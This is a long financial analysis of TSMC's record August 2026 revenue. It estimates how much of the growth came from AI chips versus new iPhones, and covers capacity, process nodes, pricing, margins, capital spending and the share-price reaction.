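The warning also applies to a limited part of the business. Smartphones, connected devices and consumer electronics together brought in 26% of third-quarter revenue, according to 张's transcript. High-performance computing (HPC), which includes AI accelerators, brought in 68%, but some of that came from chips for personal computers, whose makers face the same component prices.

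Wei was much more confident about AI. TSMC had sent staff to check construction progress and power supply at U.S. data centers, and Wei said the results were good. These checks matter for the forecast because customers can order more chips than they have the space or electricity to use, and TSMC would not see the problem in its orders until customers cut them. Wei also suggested that TSMC's earlier estimate of AI accelerator growth through 2029 might be too low, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

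TSMC expects to more than double its annual 2nm capacity in 2027, which supports the same conclusion. It gave its first growth forecast for 2026 in January, with its fourth-quarter results, so its first forecast for 2027 will probably come in January 2027.

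## How much of the growth came from AI chips

TSMC's August release doesn't mention AI, so the claim that AI drove the record has to be checked against the company's quarterly sales breakdowns.

Chang and Kao reported on 10 September that analysts credited AI and new smartphones for the growth, but they didn't name the analysts or say how much each factor contributed. Their article's headline mentions only AI, whereas TrendForce News opened its report that day with the boost from Apple's new iPhones. In October, analysts again credited AI and smartphones for TSMC's record quarter, according to Focus Taiwan.

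The quarterly breakdowns allow an estimate of each driver's contribution, but they work better for growth over a year than for a single month.

### Sales by category

TSMC sorts its sales by the kind of product a chip goes into. The table shows each category's revenue in US dollars, calculated by multiplying its published share by TSMC's total revenue.

| US$ billion (share of revenue) | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change over the year |
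|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing (HPC) | 18.9 (57%) | 26.5 (66%) | 31.8 (68%) | +12.9 |
| Smartphones | 9.9 (30%) | 8.8 (22%) | 9.8 (21%) | −0.1 |
| Connected devices | 1.7 (5%) | 2.0 (5%) | 1.9 (4%) | +0.2 |
| Automotive | 1.7 (5%) | 1.6 (4%) | 1.9 (4%) | +0.2 |
| Consumer electronics | 0.3 (1%) | 0.4 (1%) | 0.5 (1%) | +0.1 |
| Other | 0.7 (2%) | 0.8 (2%) | 0.9 (2%) | +0.3 |
| Total | 33.1 | 40.2 | 46.7 | +13.6 |

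The HPC shares of 57% and 66% are from TSMC's own earnings call transcripts. The 68% is from 张's transcript of the October call and also appears in 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). The other shares for the third quarter of 2025 are from The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

HPC sales rose by about US$12.9 billion, or 68%, accounting for about 95% of TSMC's revenue increase. Sales in all other categories combined rose by 5%. TSMC rounds each category's share of revenue to a whole percentage, so HPC's contribution to the increase could be from 92% to 98%.

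In NT$, HPC contributed slightly less of the growth, about 90%, because the weaker currency raised the reported sales of every category. Smartphone sales, for example, were flat in US dollars but rose by about NT$17 billion.

The third quarter of 2025 is a fair base for this comparison because HPC's 57% share that quarter was close to the 58% TSMC reported for the whole year in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

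Nearly all of the growth in HPC sales came in 2026. Sales fell slightly from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, to about US$18.6 billion, then rose to US$21.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on the 61% share in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, they were 71% above their level in the fourth quarter of 2025.

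### AI accelerators and the rest of HPC

HPC is a much wider category than AI. *TSMC posts record quarter results*, an article on the third quarter of 2025, calls it "broad and somewhat ambiguous" because it ranges from cheap PC processors and game-console chips to data-center processors and AI accelerators. HPC also includes networking chips, which move data between machines in a data center.

TSMC has published only a rough, full-year figure for AI accelerators alone. In January 2026, it said they brought in a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerator sales were US$21 billion to US$23 billion, less than a third of HPC sales of about US$71 billion.

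The figure is low partly because TSMC defines accelerators narrowly. EconoTimes reports that the measure leaves out server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, called the definition "narrow" on the October 2025 call. A JPMorgan analyst asked on the same call whether AI would end up close to 30% of revenue for the year, according to The Motley Fool's transcript. The figure TSMC gave three months later was far lower.

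TSMC has not disclosed accelerators' share of revenue for any quarter of 2026, so their contribution to the latest growth has to be estimated. The next table starts from an assumed share of 18% in the third quarter of 2025, or about US$6.0 billion, and shows what different growth rates would imply a year later.

| Growth in accelerator sales | Accelerator sales, Q3 2026 (US$ billion) | Share of revenue | Share of TSMC's increase | Growth in the rest of HPC |
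|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 9.4 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 100% | 11.9 | 26% | 44% | 54% |
| 150% | 14.9 | 32% | 66% | 31% |
| 217% | 18.9 | 40% | 95% | 0% |

The lowest rate, 57%, is about what TSMC forecast in January, when it expected accelerator revenue to grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. That five-year average is probably too low for 2026. When an analyst asked for an updated forecast in July, Wei declined to give a number but said growth was "stronger than what we said before", according to TSMC's transcript. He repeated the point in October. TSMC's January forecast for total revenue is also out of date. It expected growth of nearly 25% a year from 2024, which would make 2026 revenue about 56% higher than in 2024. If revenue grows 44% this year, it will be about 96% higher than in 2024.

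The highest rate is also unlikely, because it would require that no other HPC product grew. In 2025, HPC supplied more than three-quarters of TSMC's added revenue in dollars. Accelerators supplied only about a quarter of the added revenue, if their 2024 share was in the "mid-teens", as the JPMorgan analyst recalled. On those figures, the rest of HPC grew by nearly half in 2025.

Accelerators therefore probably supplied around half of TSMC's growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The two middle rows, at 44% and 66%, fit the evidence better than either extreme. The estimate is rough because it starts from a rounded annual share and the mix of TSMC's HPC sales could have changed considerably within a year.

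AI probably accounts for much of the remaining HPC growth too. In July, TSMC said AI data centers were using more CPUs because of agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps rather than answering one question. An agent runs programs, searches files and calls other software, and CPUs do most of that work. In October, Wei said AI was also raising demand for networking chips, according to 张's transcript.

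PC chips are a less likely source of the growth. Wei said in April that higher memory prices had made the PC and smartphone markets "a little bit softer", according to TSMC's transcript. If PC processor sales were not growing quickly, most of the extra HPC revenue must have come from data centers. But some data-center CPUs run ordinary websites and company databases, and TSMC doesn't separate these from CPUs bought for AI. When a Citigroup analyst asked in July about the outlook for each type of AI chip, Wei would not give specific numbers.

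"Driven by AI demand" is a good description of the past year's growth if it covers everything that goes into an AI data center. The sales figures limit AI data centers' share of the growth to about 95%, and the weak PC market suggests the share was well over half. TSMC has not published the figures needed to show that accelerators alone supplied most of the growth.

TSMC's January forecasts imply that accelerators will bring in nearly half of its revenue in 2029, up from roughly 15% in 2024. Accelerator sales, growing at 57% a year, would reach about nine and a half times their 2024 level, while total revenue, growing at 25% a year, would triple. Early in 2025 the company had forecast accelerator growth in the mid-40s percent a year, which would have multiplied sales by a little over six in the same period.

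### How much the new iPhones added

Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 9 September, the day before TSMC reported its August revenue, according to *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026). TrendForce News also lists a third model, the iPhone Duo. All three use the A20 Pro chip, and TSMC delivers more of these chips in the months before the launch as Apple builds up stock.

Smartphone chips contributed nothing to TSMC's growth in dollars over the year. Their sales were about US$9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and US$9.8 billion a year later, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The new iPhones could still have sold well, because the category also includes chips for other companies' phones, and Wei said in April that expensive phones were doing better than cheap ones. Sales of the A20 Pro also partly replaced sales of the processors in older iPhones.

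Phones account for a larger share of the growth when the comparison is with the previous quarter. Smartphone sales rose 10% and HPC sales rose 22% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's transcript. Applying those rates to second-quarter sales in NT$ gives increases of about NT$28 billion for phones and NT$184 billion for HPC, or about 12% and 82% of the company's total increase of NT$224 billion.

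A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, phones accounted for about 85% of TSMC's revenue growth in NT$ from the previous quarter. TSMC reported that smartphone sales rose 19% while HPC sales were flat. *TSMC posts record quarter results* attributes the rise in phone chips mainly to the iPhone 17. Based on that quarter, an analyst could reasonably have expected phones to be important again in August 2026.

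August's NT$47 billion rise from July is harder to break down because TSMC reports smartphone sales only quarterly, but two rough methods give similar answers.

The first assumes that July's smartphone sales equalled the second quarter's monthly average, about NT$93 billion, and that the rest of the third quarter's smartphone sales were split equally between August and September. August's smartphone sales would then have been NT$14 billion to NT$17 billion higher than July's, or 30% to 36% of the total rise. The range comes from calculating smartphone sales in two ways, from TSMC's published growth rate and from smartphones' rounded share of revenue.

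The second method estimates the seasonal effect from the previous year. Total revenue rose by about NT$13 billion from July to August 2025, in a quarter when phones supplied most of the growth. An effect of that size would explain about 27% of the rise in August 2026. This estimate may be high, because the phone season added about NT$28 billion over the whole quarter in 2026, compared with about NT$47 billion in 2025.

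The first estimate could also be too high because stocking-up for the iPhones began earlier. TrendForce found that it was already supporting TSMC's sales in the second quarter. If so, July's phone sales were probably above the second-quarter average, and phone sales rose less in August than estimated. The early orders can't have been very large, since TSMC's total smartphone sales fell 4% in the second quarter. But if TSMC delivered more iPhone processors in August than in September, both methods underestimate how much phones contributed to August's rise in revenue.

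With those reservations, phones probably supplied around a quarter to a third of the increase from July to August, and HPC most of the rest, so the analysts were right to mention both. New iPhones help to explain the 10.1% rise from July, but they explain very little of the 53.3% rise from August 2025, because revenue in that month already included chips for that year's iPhones.

Phones may have helped October's record too. TSMC's smartphone sales rose another 11% in the fourth quarter of 2025, to 32% of revenue, then fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026. If the pattern repeats, phones will make up more of fourth-quarter revenue than they otherwise would, and HPC's share could stop rising for a while even if AI sales keep growing.

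### Customers and evidence from outside TSMC

TSMC's customer list is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI accelerators and AMD's server CPUs and graphics processors, according to 권. Orders from AMD could therefore count as accelerators, other HPC products or both.

An analyst from Arete Research suggested in July that TSMC's five largest customers were becoming a larger share of its business than ever before. Wei replied that this did not concern him and that the AI industry had many new companies, some growing very quickly. More AI customers would reduce TSMC's dependence on Nvidia but not on AI spending, because the new customers sell to the same market. Wei described cloud companies as the main buyers of its customers' products.

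Kwon also treats Samsung's results as confirmation of the AI chip boom. On 8 October, the day TSMC reported its September revenue, Samsung announced that its third-quarter sales had risen 127% from a year earlier to 195 trillion won, and its operating profit had risen 783% to 107.4 trillion won.

Samsung has different customers from TSMC, so its results are a useful check. They support the claim that demand for AI equipment was very strong in the same months, because AI servers need large amounts of memory and Samsung is a major memory maker. But they are a poor guide to how much AI demand raised TSMC's revenue. Samsung's profit rose several times as fast as its sales, which suggests that much higher memory prices were an important cause, and TSMC doesn't sell memory.

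TrendForce found that AI processors had filled TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines in the second quarter, which is more direct evidence because it concerns TSMC's own factories. HPC sales rose a further 22% in the third quarter, so demand for these chips had clearly not fallen by August.

TSMC's sales to AI companies don't exactly measure chip use, since a delivered chip counts as revenue even if it goes into storage. This is partly why TSMC checks data centers. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast but did not trust the total, because "all the truth together is not a truth". Several chip designers may be counting on the same cloud company's order. Such double counting would affect forecasts more than August's revenue, which came from chips that customers had already accepted.

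TSMC's sales may also understate how much its AI customers wanted to buy. In July Wei said tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and that TSMC was working with them to divide the available wafers among CPUs, graphics processors and other accelerators. In October he said the gap between supply and demand was still large, 郑 reports. TSMC was adding capacity, but customers kept raising their orders, and Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow.

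## How capacity, new processes and prices turn orders into revenue

TSMC cannot fill every order for its newest chips, so its revenue depends on how many wafers its factories can finish as well as on demand. It also depends on wafer prices and on sales of packaging and other services. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, and in January TSMC expected a "low-teens" percentage for 2026. At 12%, packaging would have accounted for about NT$62 billion of August's revenue.

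Some of these things can change within a month, while others take years.

| What changes | How soon it can affect revenue |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate and delivery dates | Within days |
| Number and type of wafers started | About three to six months |
| Prices | Usually once a year, around January |
| Output of existing factories | Gradually, through higher productivity and converted equipment |
| New factories | Two to three years |
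| New processes | Five to seven years |

The timelines for factories and processes come from TSMC's earnings calls. The timing of price changes comes from an Arete Research analyst, who referred on the January call to annual negotiations around that time of year. August's 10.1% rise from July therefore came mostly from wafers that TSMC had started months earlier and the timing of their delivery to customers.

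### From order to revenue

A chip goes through several steps before it counts as revenue:

1. The customer and TSMC choose a process and plan capacity, which they now begin at least two to three years ahead.
2. The customer places a firm order, and TSMC starts blank wafers on the production line.
3. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer over several months.
4. TSMC or another company tests the chips, cuts them from the wafer and packages them.
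5. The customer takes delivery, and TSMC books the sale.

Industry figures suggest that an advanced chip takes roughly three to six months from the start of production to delivery. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and more than six months for complex chips. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*, from the staffing firm ALKU, gives 14 to 20 weeks for processing wafers on advanced nodes and up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. Neither organization measured TSMC's production.

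TSMC's 2nm chips fit these times, however. High-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TrendForce News reports that the chips first brought in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, three to nine months later, though a new process is probably slower than an established one.

TSMC's inventory suggests a similar production time. At the end of September it equalled 82 days of production costs, according to 张's transcript. If all of it were unfinished wafers gaining cost at a steady rate, each would carry on average half its final cost, so production would take about twice as long, or 23 weeks. The actual time is probably shorter, because inventory also includes raw materials and finished goods.

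Chips that took 14 to 20 weeks to make and were counted as revenue in mid-August would have started production between late March and early May. Those that took the full 26 weeks would have started in mid-February. Customers therefore probably ordered most of the advanced chips in August's revenue between February and early May 2026, and some earlier.

August's record is thus a sign of what AI companies wanted in the spring. By the same arithmetic, if customers had cut their orders in mid-October, most of the effect on TSMC's revenue would have come between late January and mid-April 2027. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that investors were worried in mid-October about how AI companies would pay for their data centers. Neither August's revenue nor October's could confirm or dispel those worries.

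TSMC's revenue forecasts are a more current sign of demand, because the company makes them knowing its latest orders. Inventory can also be an early sign. It rose from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 87 at the end of June, and TSMC attributed the second-quarter increase mainly to the start of 2nm production. It then fell to 82 days as wafer shipments increased. Some of the chips behind August's record revenue were probably already in inventory in June.

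### Sales by process node

Almost all of TSMC's recent growth has come from its newest nodes. The table shows each node's share of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging. The growth rates are based on US dollar revenue and assume wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue.

| Process node | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth over the quarter | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | – | 3% | 8% | Roughly tripled | – |
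| 3nm | 23% | 30% | 33% | +28% | +103% |
| 5nm | 37% | 33% | 28% | −1% | +7% |
| 7nm | 14% | 11% | 10% | +6% | +1% |
| Older nodes | 26% | 23% | 21% | +6% | +14% |

By these estimates, 2nm and 3nm together accounted for about 90% of the increase from the second quarter to the third, and about 85% of the increase over the year. The estimates are rough, especially for 2nm, because TSMC rounds the shares to the nearest percent.

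Sales of 5nm chips were flat over the quarter even though AI processors had filled those production lines. TSMC has been converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, so the lower share for 5nm is not evidence of weaker demand.

The 2nm process started slowly, with second-quarter revenue about 51% below analysts' forecasts, according to *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026). In the third quarter, 2nm revenue rose by roughly NT$70 billion, while smartphone sales rose by an estimated NT$28 billion. The new iPhones use 2nm chips, but unless those chips replaced many older phone processors, much of the 2nm increase must have come from other products.

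Finance chief Wendell Huang said in January that TSMC charges more per wafer for each new node, which raises its average price across all wafers. The equipment needed to make 2nm wafers costs substantially more than the equipment for the same number of 3nm wafers.

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) mentions speculation that 2nm would cost 10% to 20% more than 3nm. If so, a factory that switched from 3nm to 2nm would earn 10% to 20% more from the same number of wafers.

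### Price increases in 2026

TSMC also appears to have raised prices for its existing advanced nodes, but the reports disagree about the size of the increase:

- TrendForce, citing Taiwanese newspapers, reported average increases of 3% to 5% from January 2026 for 5nm and newer nodes. One of the newspapers suggested 3% to 10%.
- Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, citing DigiTimes, reported increases of up to 10% that would vary by customer and type of chip.
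- GMT8 Press' *Institutions* (2026) reported in March that TSMC had raised prices for 5/4nm, 3nm and 2nm, citing TrendForce, but gave no percentages.
- LeoDex's *TSMC signals gradual chip price hikes* reported that TSMC was considering a further increase of up to 15% for 3nm in the second half of 2026.

TSMC did not confirm any of these percentages on its January or July call. The reports of a price increase in January agree fairly well with one another, but the report of a second increase for 3nm is much weaker evidence. The second increase matters for August because a mid-year price rise could have contributed to the growth in revenue from July.

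The January price increases can explain only a small part of the growth over the year. In the third quarter, 3nm and 5nm accounted for 61% of wafer revenue. If their prices rose 3% to 5%, TSMC's revenue at the old prices would still have grown about 37% to 39% in US dollars, compared with the actual 41%. If they rose 10%, it would have grown about 33%.

Huang said in January that price increases over the past few years had only covered inflation in equipment, material and labor costs. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive it. TSMC has an obvious reason to tell customers this, but its second-quarter results partly support it. Qasim and Tyagi found that wafer shipments were 4.8% above analysts' forecasts that quarter, while average wafer prices were below them. The slow start of 2nm probably contributed to the lower average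 price.

The average price can rise much faster than the price of any one kind of wafer. The Arete analyst estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose by around 20% in 2025, partly because advanced wafers made up more of the total. TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% in dollars that year, which implies the number of wafers grew by only about 11% after allowing for the faster growth of packaging.

### Why revenue follows capacity

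TSMC's factories were close to full before August. Qasim and Tyagi put utilization, the share of capacity in use, at 96.6% in the second quarter, about four percentage points above analysts' forecasts. On the day TSMC released its August revenue, *AI칩 주문 폭주…TSMC 8월 매출 53% 급증 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) described the company's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines as still effectively full.

Packaging capacity and chip-testing equipment were also scarce. When an analyst asked on the July call about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology, Wei said he hoped it would succeed because TSMC could sell more wafers if customers could package them elsewhere.

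In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst who assumed that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% higher than TSMC could supply asked Wei about the gap. Wei called it "very big" but would not put a number on it. In October, TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박.

The shortage affects only some of TSMC's products. Wei said in July that among older nodes, only power-management chips and sensors were in short supply, and he linked both to AI data centers. Demand for most other chips on those nodes was not especially strong.

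When a production line is full, an extra order makes the queue longer without adding to this month's revenue. Revenue grows when TSMC makes more wafers, makes more expensive ones or raises prices. A fall in demand may not affect revenue right away either. If the Deutsche Bank analyst's assumption was right, customers could have cut their orders for the newest chips by 23% to 33% before TSMC had any unused capacity. August's revenue is therefore good evidence that demand at least matched supply, but it can't show whether demand was rising or falling.

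It is less clear how TSMC increased revenue by 41% in a year when its factories were this full. According to 박, TSMC said that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. If capacity grew at that rate over the past year, most of the revenue growth must have come from more expensive wafers, higher utilization and packaging. But the analysts whose forecasts Qasim and Tyagi compiled in July expected growth to come mainly from higher volumes and utilization, and less from prices. TSMC's historical figure and the analysts' expectations could both be right if the new 2nm factories expanded capacity unusually fast in 2026.

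### Capital spending and later revenue

TSMC plans capital spending of US$60 billion to US$64 billion in 2026, mostly on factories and equipment. The midpoint is about 52% more than the US$40.9 billion it spent in 2025. In January it had planned US$52 billion to US$56 billion. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason for the increase, but he also said equipment had become more expensive, so capacity will grow less than spending.

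About 70% to 80% of the money is for advanced processes and about 10% for specialty ones. The remaining 10% to 20% covers packaging, testing, the masks that carry circuit patterns, and other items.

Very little of this spending could have affected August's revenue. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that most of the new supply would arrive in 2028 and 2029. TSMC built the factories behind August's record largely with earlier, much smaller budgets, such as the US$29.8 billion it spent in 2024.

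For 2026 and 2027, TSMC is relying mainly on getting more wafers out of its existing factories. It is raising their productivity, converting 5nm equipment to 3nm and letting its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines support one another. New 3nm factories will add to this later. 张's transcript gives these dates for the start of volume production:

| New 3nm factory | Planned start |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
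| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (additional factory) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

TSMC kept its 2026 budget unchanged in October. Nordqvist reports spending of US$13.84 billion in the third quarter and US$40.64 billion in the first nine months. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, TSMC has to spend US$19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. Equipment is in short supply, so some of that spending could slip into 2027, and some of the new capacity could be delayed.

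Capital spending is a better guide than monthly revenue to how much demand TSMC expects in the late 2020s. But if AI companies need fewer chips by 2028 than TSMC expects, the company will own expensive factories that it cannot fill. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about that risk.

### Profit and gross margin

TSMC's net profit was a record NT$763.06 billion in the third quarter, 68.7% more than a year earlier. Profit grew faster than revenue because gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4%.

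TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 17.6% from the second quarter, but net profit rose only 8.0% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Profit grew more slowly mostly because a NT$63 billion gain on shares in Vanguard, another chipmaker, had raised second-quarter profit. Without that gain, earnings per share would have risen by about 18%.

Operating profit, which excludes such gains, is a better measure of the chip business. It rose by about 14.5%, based on TSMC's revenue and operating margins. That was less than the rise in revenue because gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third. At the second quarter's margin, TSMC would have earned about NT$19 billion more in gross profit.

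TSMC attributed the lower margin mainly to 2nm. A new process is expensive at first because the company has to pay for equipment before the factory reaches full output, and fewer of the early chips usually work. In July, TSMC expected 2nm to reduce gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. Overall gross margin fell by only 1.3 points, so high demand and cost savings evidently offset much of the effect.

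Gross margin also fell less than TSMC had forecast. It was 66.4%, 0.4 points above the midpoint of the company's guidance of 65% to 67%. Operating margin was 58.7%, above the forecast range of 56% to 58%. The fall in gross margin was therefore a planned cost of introducing 2nm and is weak evidence about demand.

A new process can earn below-average margins for years. In January, TSMC expected the margin on 3nm to reach the company average only during 2026, although 3nm supplied 24% of wafer revenue in 2025. If 2nm follows the same pattern, it will add to revenue well before it earns an average margin.

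Factories outside Taiwan also reduce TSMC's gross margin because they cost more to run. In October, TSMC estimated that their expansion would lower the margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of two to three. Two points of third-quarter revenue is about NT$30 billion. TSMC expects the effect to reach three to four points over the next several years as more factories open in the United States.

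TSMC again forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter. The midpoint, 66%, is another 0.4 points below the third-quarter result.

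## How markets read the report

Chip shares fell during the summer but had partly recovered by the time TSMC published its August revenue. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's July Revenue Jumps 44.7% Year-on-Year* (2026) linked the fall to doubts about whether companies would profit from their spending on AI. Those doubts matter to TSMC because cloud companies, the main buyers of its customers' chips, could order fewer if their data centers earn too little.

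The Taiex, the main index of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, rose more than 700 points on 7 September to its second-highest close, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex closes at 2nd-highest level led by semiconductor stocks* (2026). TSMC is the largest company in the index. Investors bought big chip companies after a US rally in which the PHLX index of chip shares gained more than 3% on Friday, 4 September, as reported in 自由時報's *美股收盤》三大指數下跌、費半飆逾3％ 台積電ADR漲近3％* (2026).

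TSMC's shares also trade in New York as American depositary receipts (ADRs). The ADRs rose nearly 3% on 4 September. They gained another 2.35% on 8 September, the next US trading day, although fighting between the United States and Iran had pushed up oil prices and most US indexes fell, according to 自由時報's *美股收盤》三大指數收黑僅費半獨強 台積電ADR上漲2.35％* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from investors who expected strong August revenue.

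TSMC's ADRs were priced at US$435 on 9 September, still 9% below their 52-week high of US$479 (Raghunath, 2026, *TSMC Reports Record August Revenue Driven By Strong Global Demand*).

### Share prices from 9 to 14 September

TSMC's shares fell in Taipei on all four trading days around the report.

| Date | TSMC close (NT$) | Change | Taiex close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 2,465 | −0.20% | 47,183.36 | +0.16% |
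| 10 September | 2,450 | −0.61% | 46,940.49 | −0.51% |
| 11 September | 2,410 | −1.63% | 46,184.85 | −1.61% |
| 14 September | 2,380 | −1.24% | 45,862.52 | −0.70% |

TSMC's shares fell NT$5 on 9 September, according to 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電翻黑跌5元！台股驚險收紅77點 題材股垂淚*. Dealers blamed caution ahead of US inflation data, Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan shares edge up as TSMC falls from intraday high* (2026).

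TSMC released the August figure after the market had closed on 10 September, so that day's fall was not a reaction to it. *快訊／台積電開獎！ 8月營收飆5148億再破紀錄* (高, 2026) reported both the revenue and the day's closing price at 13:35, five minutes after trading in Taipei ends. *AI芯片需求持续旺盛！台积电8月营收同比猛增53% 创历史新高* (东方财富网, 2026) also puts the 0.61% fall before the release.

Most of that day's selling came at the opening. 陳 (2026) reports in *美債+油價拖累！台積電跌20元至2450 台股摔近400點失守47K* that TSMC's shares were down NT$20 at NT$2,445 by 09:05. 陳 blamed oil at more than US$101 a barrel and a US government bond buyback that was smaller than investors had expected. The shares regained NT$5 by the close. The Taiex lost 0.51%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 0.51%* (2026).

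New York was the first major market where investors could respond to the figure. The ADRs fell about 1.1% in early trading on 10 September, to US$430.42, according to Duprey (2026), in *Taiwan Semiconductor September Revenue Surges 53% and Can't Keep Up With Demand* (the headline names the wrong month). Duprey suggests that investors saw the report as news about TSMC alone, and mentions a remark in Barron's that the record was not lifting other chipmakers. But TSMC's own shares had not risen either, so there was no TSMC gain for other chipmakers to share.

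Taipei investors could first respond on 11 September, when TSMC's shares fell 1.63% (林, *快訊／台股收盤大跌755.64點 台積電跌40元至2410*, 2026) and the Taiex fell 1.61% (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close down 1.61%*, 2026). The abnormal return, which Shen used to test how investors react to monthly revenue, was therefore only about −0.02 percentage points.

If TSMC fell 1.63% and the whole Taiex fell 1.61%, the other companies in the index must also have fallen by about 1.6% on average, so TSMC's large weight in the index does not distort this comparison.

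The selling also spread well beyond TSMC and the chip industry. Shares in 1,390 Taiwanese companies fell while shares in 429 rose, and foreign investors sold NT$89.3 billion more in Taiwanese shares than they bought (黃, *台股重挫755點差點失守月線！電子權值倒一片 外資「連二賣」今提款893億*, 2026). Japanese and South Korean shares were down more than 2% that morning (鉅亨網, *〈台股開盤〉電金傳同步下殺 重挫逾900點摜破4萬6大關*, 2026).

黃 blamed soaring oil prices, signs of higher US inflation and a yield of nearly 5% on ten-year US government bonds, which led investors to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits that a company will earn years from now. For example, NT$100 of profit in ten years is worth about NT$61 today at a rate of 5% a year, but about NT$56, or 9% less, at 6%. Shares in fast-growing companies are especially sensitive to rates because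 more of their expected profit is far in the future.

These prices cannot rule out a small reaction to TSMC's report, because a market falling by more than 1% for other reasons could easily have hidden a gain of a few tenths of a percent. A large reaction in either direction would have been visible, but there was none.

### The call to slow AI development

The revenue report mattered much less to investors than news from the following weekend, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that companies should slow the development of their most advanced models for safety reasons. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, expressed support, according to *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％* (張, 2026). Investors feared that delaying new models would slow data center construction.

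On Monday, 14 September, the PHLX semiconductor index fell 5.86% and TSMC's ADRs fell 3.52%, according to 三立新聞網's *AI安全疑慮升溫、油價突破100美元！美股4大指數收黑 台積電ADR跌3.5%*. Oil prices and interest rates contributed to the fall, with the ten-year yield briefly passing 5%, its highest since October 2023. But they can't explain why chip shares fell so much more than the rest of the market, as the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost only 0.29%.

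In Taipei, where trading ended before New York opened, TSMC shares fell 1.24% that day while financial shares rose 1.94%. Investment advisers quoted in 香港中通社's *台股量縮下跌322點 失守46000點和月線* (2026) thought share prices already reflected the expected rise in US interest rates. They saw the pace of AI development, and its effect on capital spending, as the main uncertainty.

The two events show that investors cared much more about future spending than about August's sales. A possible slowdown, which President Trump immediately rejected, moved chip shares by several percent in a day, while the record monthly sales had no visible effect.

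### What investors already expected

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. Record results should therefore raise the price only if they are better than expected, and should raise it more if they also lead investors to expect higher profits in later years.

Before 10 September, investors had good reason to expect a record. To meet its third-quarter forecast, TSMC needed average monthly revenue in August and September to exceed July's record, so at least one of those months had to set a new record. Focus Taiwan also reported on 9 September that AI-related demand had pushed Taiwan's total exports to a monthly record in August.

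The size of the surprise is harder to measure because 高, Duprey and Raghunath compare August's revenue with earlier months or with TSMC's guidance, but not with analysts' forecasts for August. The nearest substitute is the analysts' consensus forecast for the whole quarter, which the data firm LSEG put at NT$1.46 trillion, based on 19 analysts, according to a Reuters report of 8 October in KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast*.

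If the consensus was about the same before the August report, analysts expected revenue of NT$992 billion for August and September combined. An even split would be about NT$496 billion a month, and August's revenue was NT$19 billion, or nearly 4%, above that. But analysts may not have expected the two months to be equal, and some may have raised their forecasts after seeing August's revenue.

A surprise of that size is worth very little by itself. TSMC has about 25.9 billion shares, so NT$19 billion is about NT$0.72 a share, even if all of it were profit. The shares cost NT$2,450, and the minimum price change is NT$5. August's revenue could have moved the price noticeably only by changing what investors expected for 2027 and beyond.

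The midpoint of TSMC's July guidance for third-quarter revenue was US$2.6 billion above what analysts had expected, more than four times the estimated surprise in August revenue. Investors therefore had most of the good news about the quarter eight weeks before the August revenue report.

On 8 October, TSMC reported third-quarter revenue 2.3% above LSEG's consensus. That gap overstates the surprise, because the consensus was out of date. Given the revenue already reported for July and August, it implied only about NT$478 billion for September, 7% less than in August. Analysts often don't revise a quarterly forecast after every monthly report, so some of the 19 forecasts in the consensus were probably several weeks old.

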